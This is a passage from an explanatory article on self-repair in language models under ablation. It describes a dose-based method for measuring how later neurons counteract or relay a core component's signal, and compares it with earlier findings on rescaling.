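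Freezing the normalisation is a common precaution, which Rushing and Nanda suggest as one way to limit the unnatural side effects of an ablation. In the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, freezing it would restore the full fall of 0.5. With an entropy neuron, however, it would erase the effect the neuron has in normal use. The ablation can be run with and without freezing, and the difference between the two results is the part of the effect that passes through the scale.

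Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which change how closely the model's predictions follow the overall frequency of each token. A test of one specific answer could easily miss this effect too.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that some later components already counteract the removed component in the intact model, and that ablation takes away what they were responding to rather than causing them to start compensating. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. To tell these apart, they varied the size of the intervention.

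Ahmad and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" differs from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that matter most for the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

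Next, they put every possible replacement value on one scale. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement, and m is the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner, then writing in the value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, its activation no longer favours either class. At −1, it has the activation that belongs to the opposite class. The standard ablation methods also have doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Here are two hypothetical pairs of statements:

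| Value written in | Dose if the activations are 5 and 1 | Dose if they are 3.2 and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean, 2.6 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −15 |

Zero ablation moves the activation past that of the opposite class in both pairs, and in the second pair it moves it far beyond anything the model would normally encounter. Mean ablation is close to neutral for the first pair but not for the second, where the two activations hardly differ. In the real data, doses from mean ablation were as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from other statements in the task gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is from the same class. Unequal doses could therefore explain some of the variation between inputs that looks like noisy self-repair.

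With the core set to a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later neuron contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it takes on the partner statement, where the core had been moved by the same amount in the opposite direction, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that between doses of −1 and +1,

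contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the neuron contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is the effect of the core's signal on that contribution. A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal is withdrawn. One with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. Two counterweights in Mistral have these fitted values:

| Dose to the core | Neuron 8773, layer 31 (−0.39 − 0.40λ) | Neuron 4907, layer 24 (0.095 − 0.093λ) |
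|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Neuron 8773 opposes the correct verdict in the intact model, and its opposition fades as the core's signal is removed and then reversed. Anyone who ablated only the core would mistake this for compensation, when the neuron has only stopped opposing the verdict. Neuron 4907 has a misleadingly small effect in the intact model because its own support for the verdict and its opposition to the core almost exactly cancel. Patching it there would suggest that it does nothing, but it affects the verdict once the core is disturbed.

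### How well does the law hold?

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that come after the core. Two thirds were single MLP neurons, and most of the others were parts of attention heads. γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of the directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They chose directions whose write vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different among other neurons.

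The figure of 68 shows that most of these directions respond to the core, but not that the response is linear, because the test measures only the slope. The evidence for linearity comes from doses left out of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

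Those doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve should predict the responses reasonably well. Joining the neighbouring measurements and fitting a quadratic curve both predicted the new measurements better than the fitted line did. The paper reports both comparisons and describes the line as a good first approximation. Past −1, the responses level off and the law fails. The results still support a gradual response, rather than one that stays flat until the core is badly damaged and then switches on.

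The weights give some further support. The better a neuron's read weights align with the core's write vector, the larger its γ tends to be in magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment predicts the neuron's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific evidence of compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the names circuit in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest was head 10.7, one of the two heads that work against the correct name, with a γ of −0.89; the next strongest had a γ of −0.13. Two heads hardly responded. The other head that works against the correct name had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters controlled head 10.7 along with the core. Head 10.7 had apparently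 been passing on much of the core's influence.

### One cause or several?

The dose experiments give good evidence that self-repair doesn't require a special mechanism for detecting damage. This agrees with part of what Rushing and Nanda found, since the MLP neurons they studied also counteracted a head in the intact model and did so less after ablation. The dose experiments also show that such responses are gradual and that researchers can measure them before removing anything.

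It is weaker evidence that self-repair has only one cause. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked, compared with 30 percent in the earlier study. These figures may not conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues moved the core towards the opposite class instead of deleting its output, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that rescaling does have an effect when a component is deleted.

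The two studies also examined different cases. Rushing and Nanda found most of their noise in ordinary text, where a passage has no opposite partner from which to calculate a dose. The dose account has so far been tested on true-or-false verdicts at a single token in four models, and on one circuit in GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law would not cover a component that had no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation, and that their results don't rule out such components.
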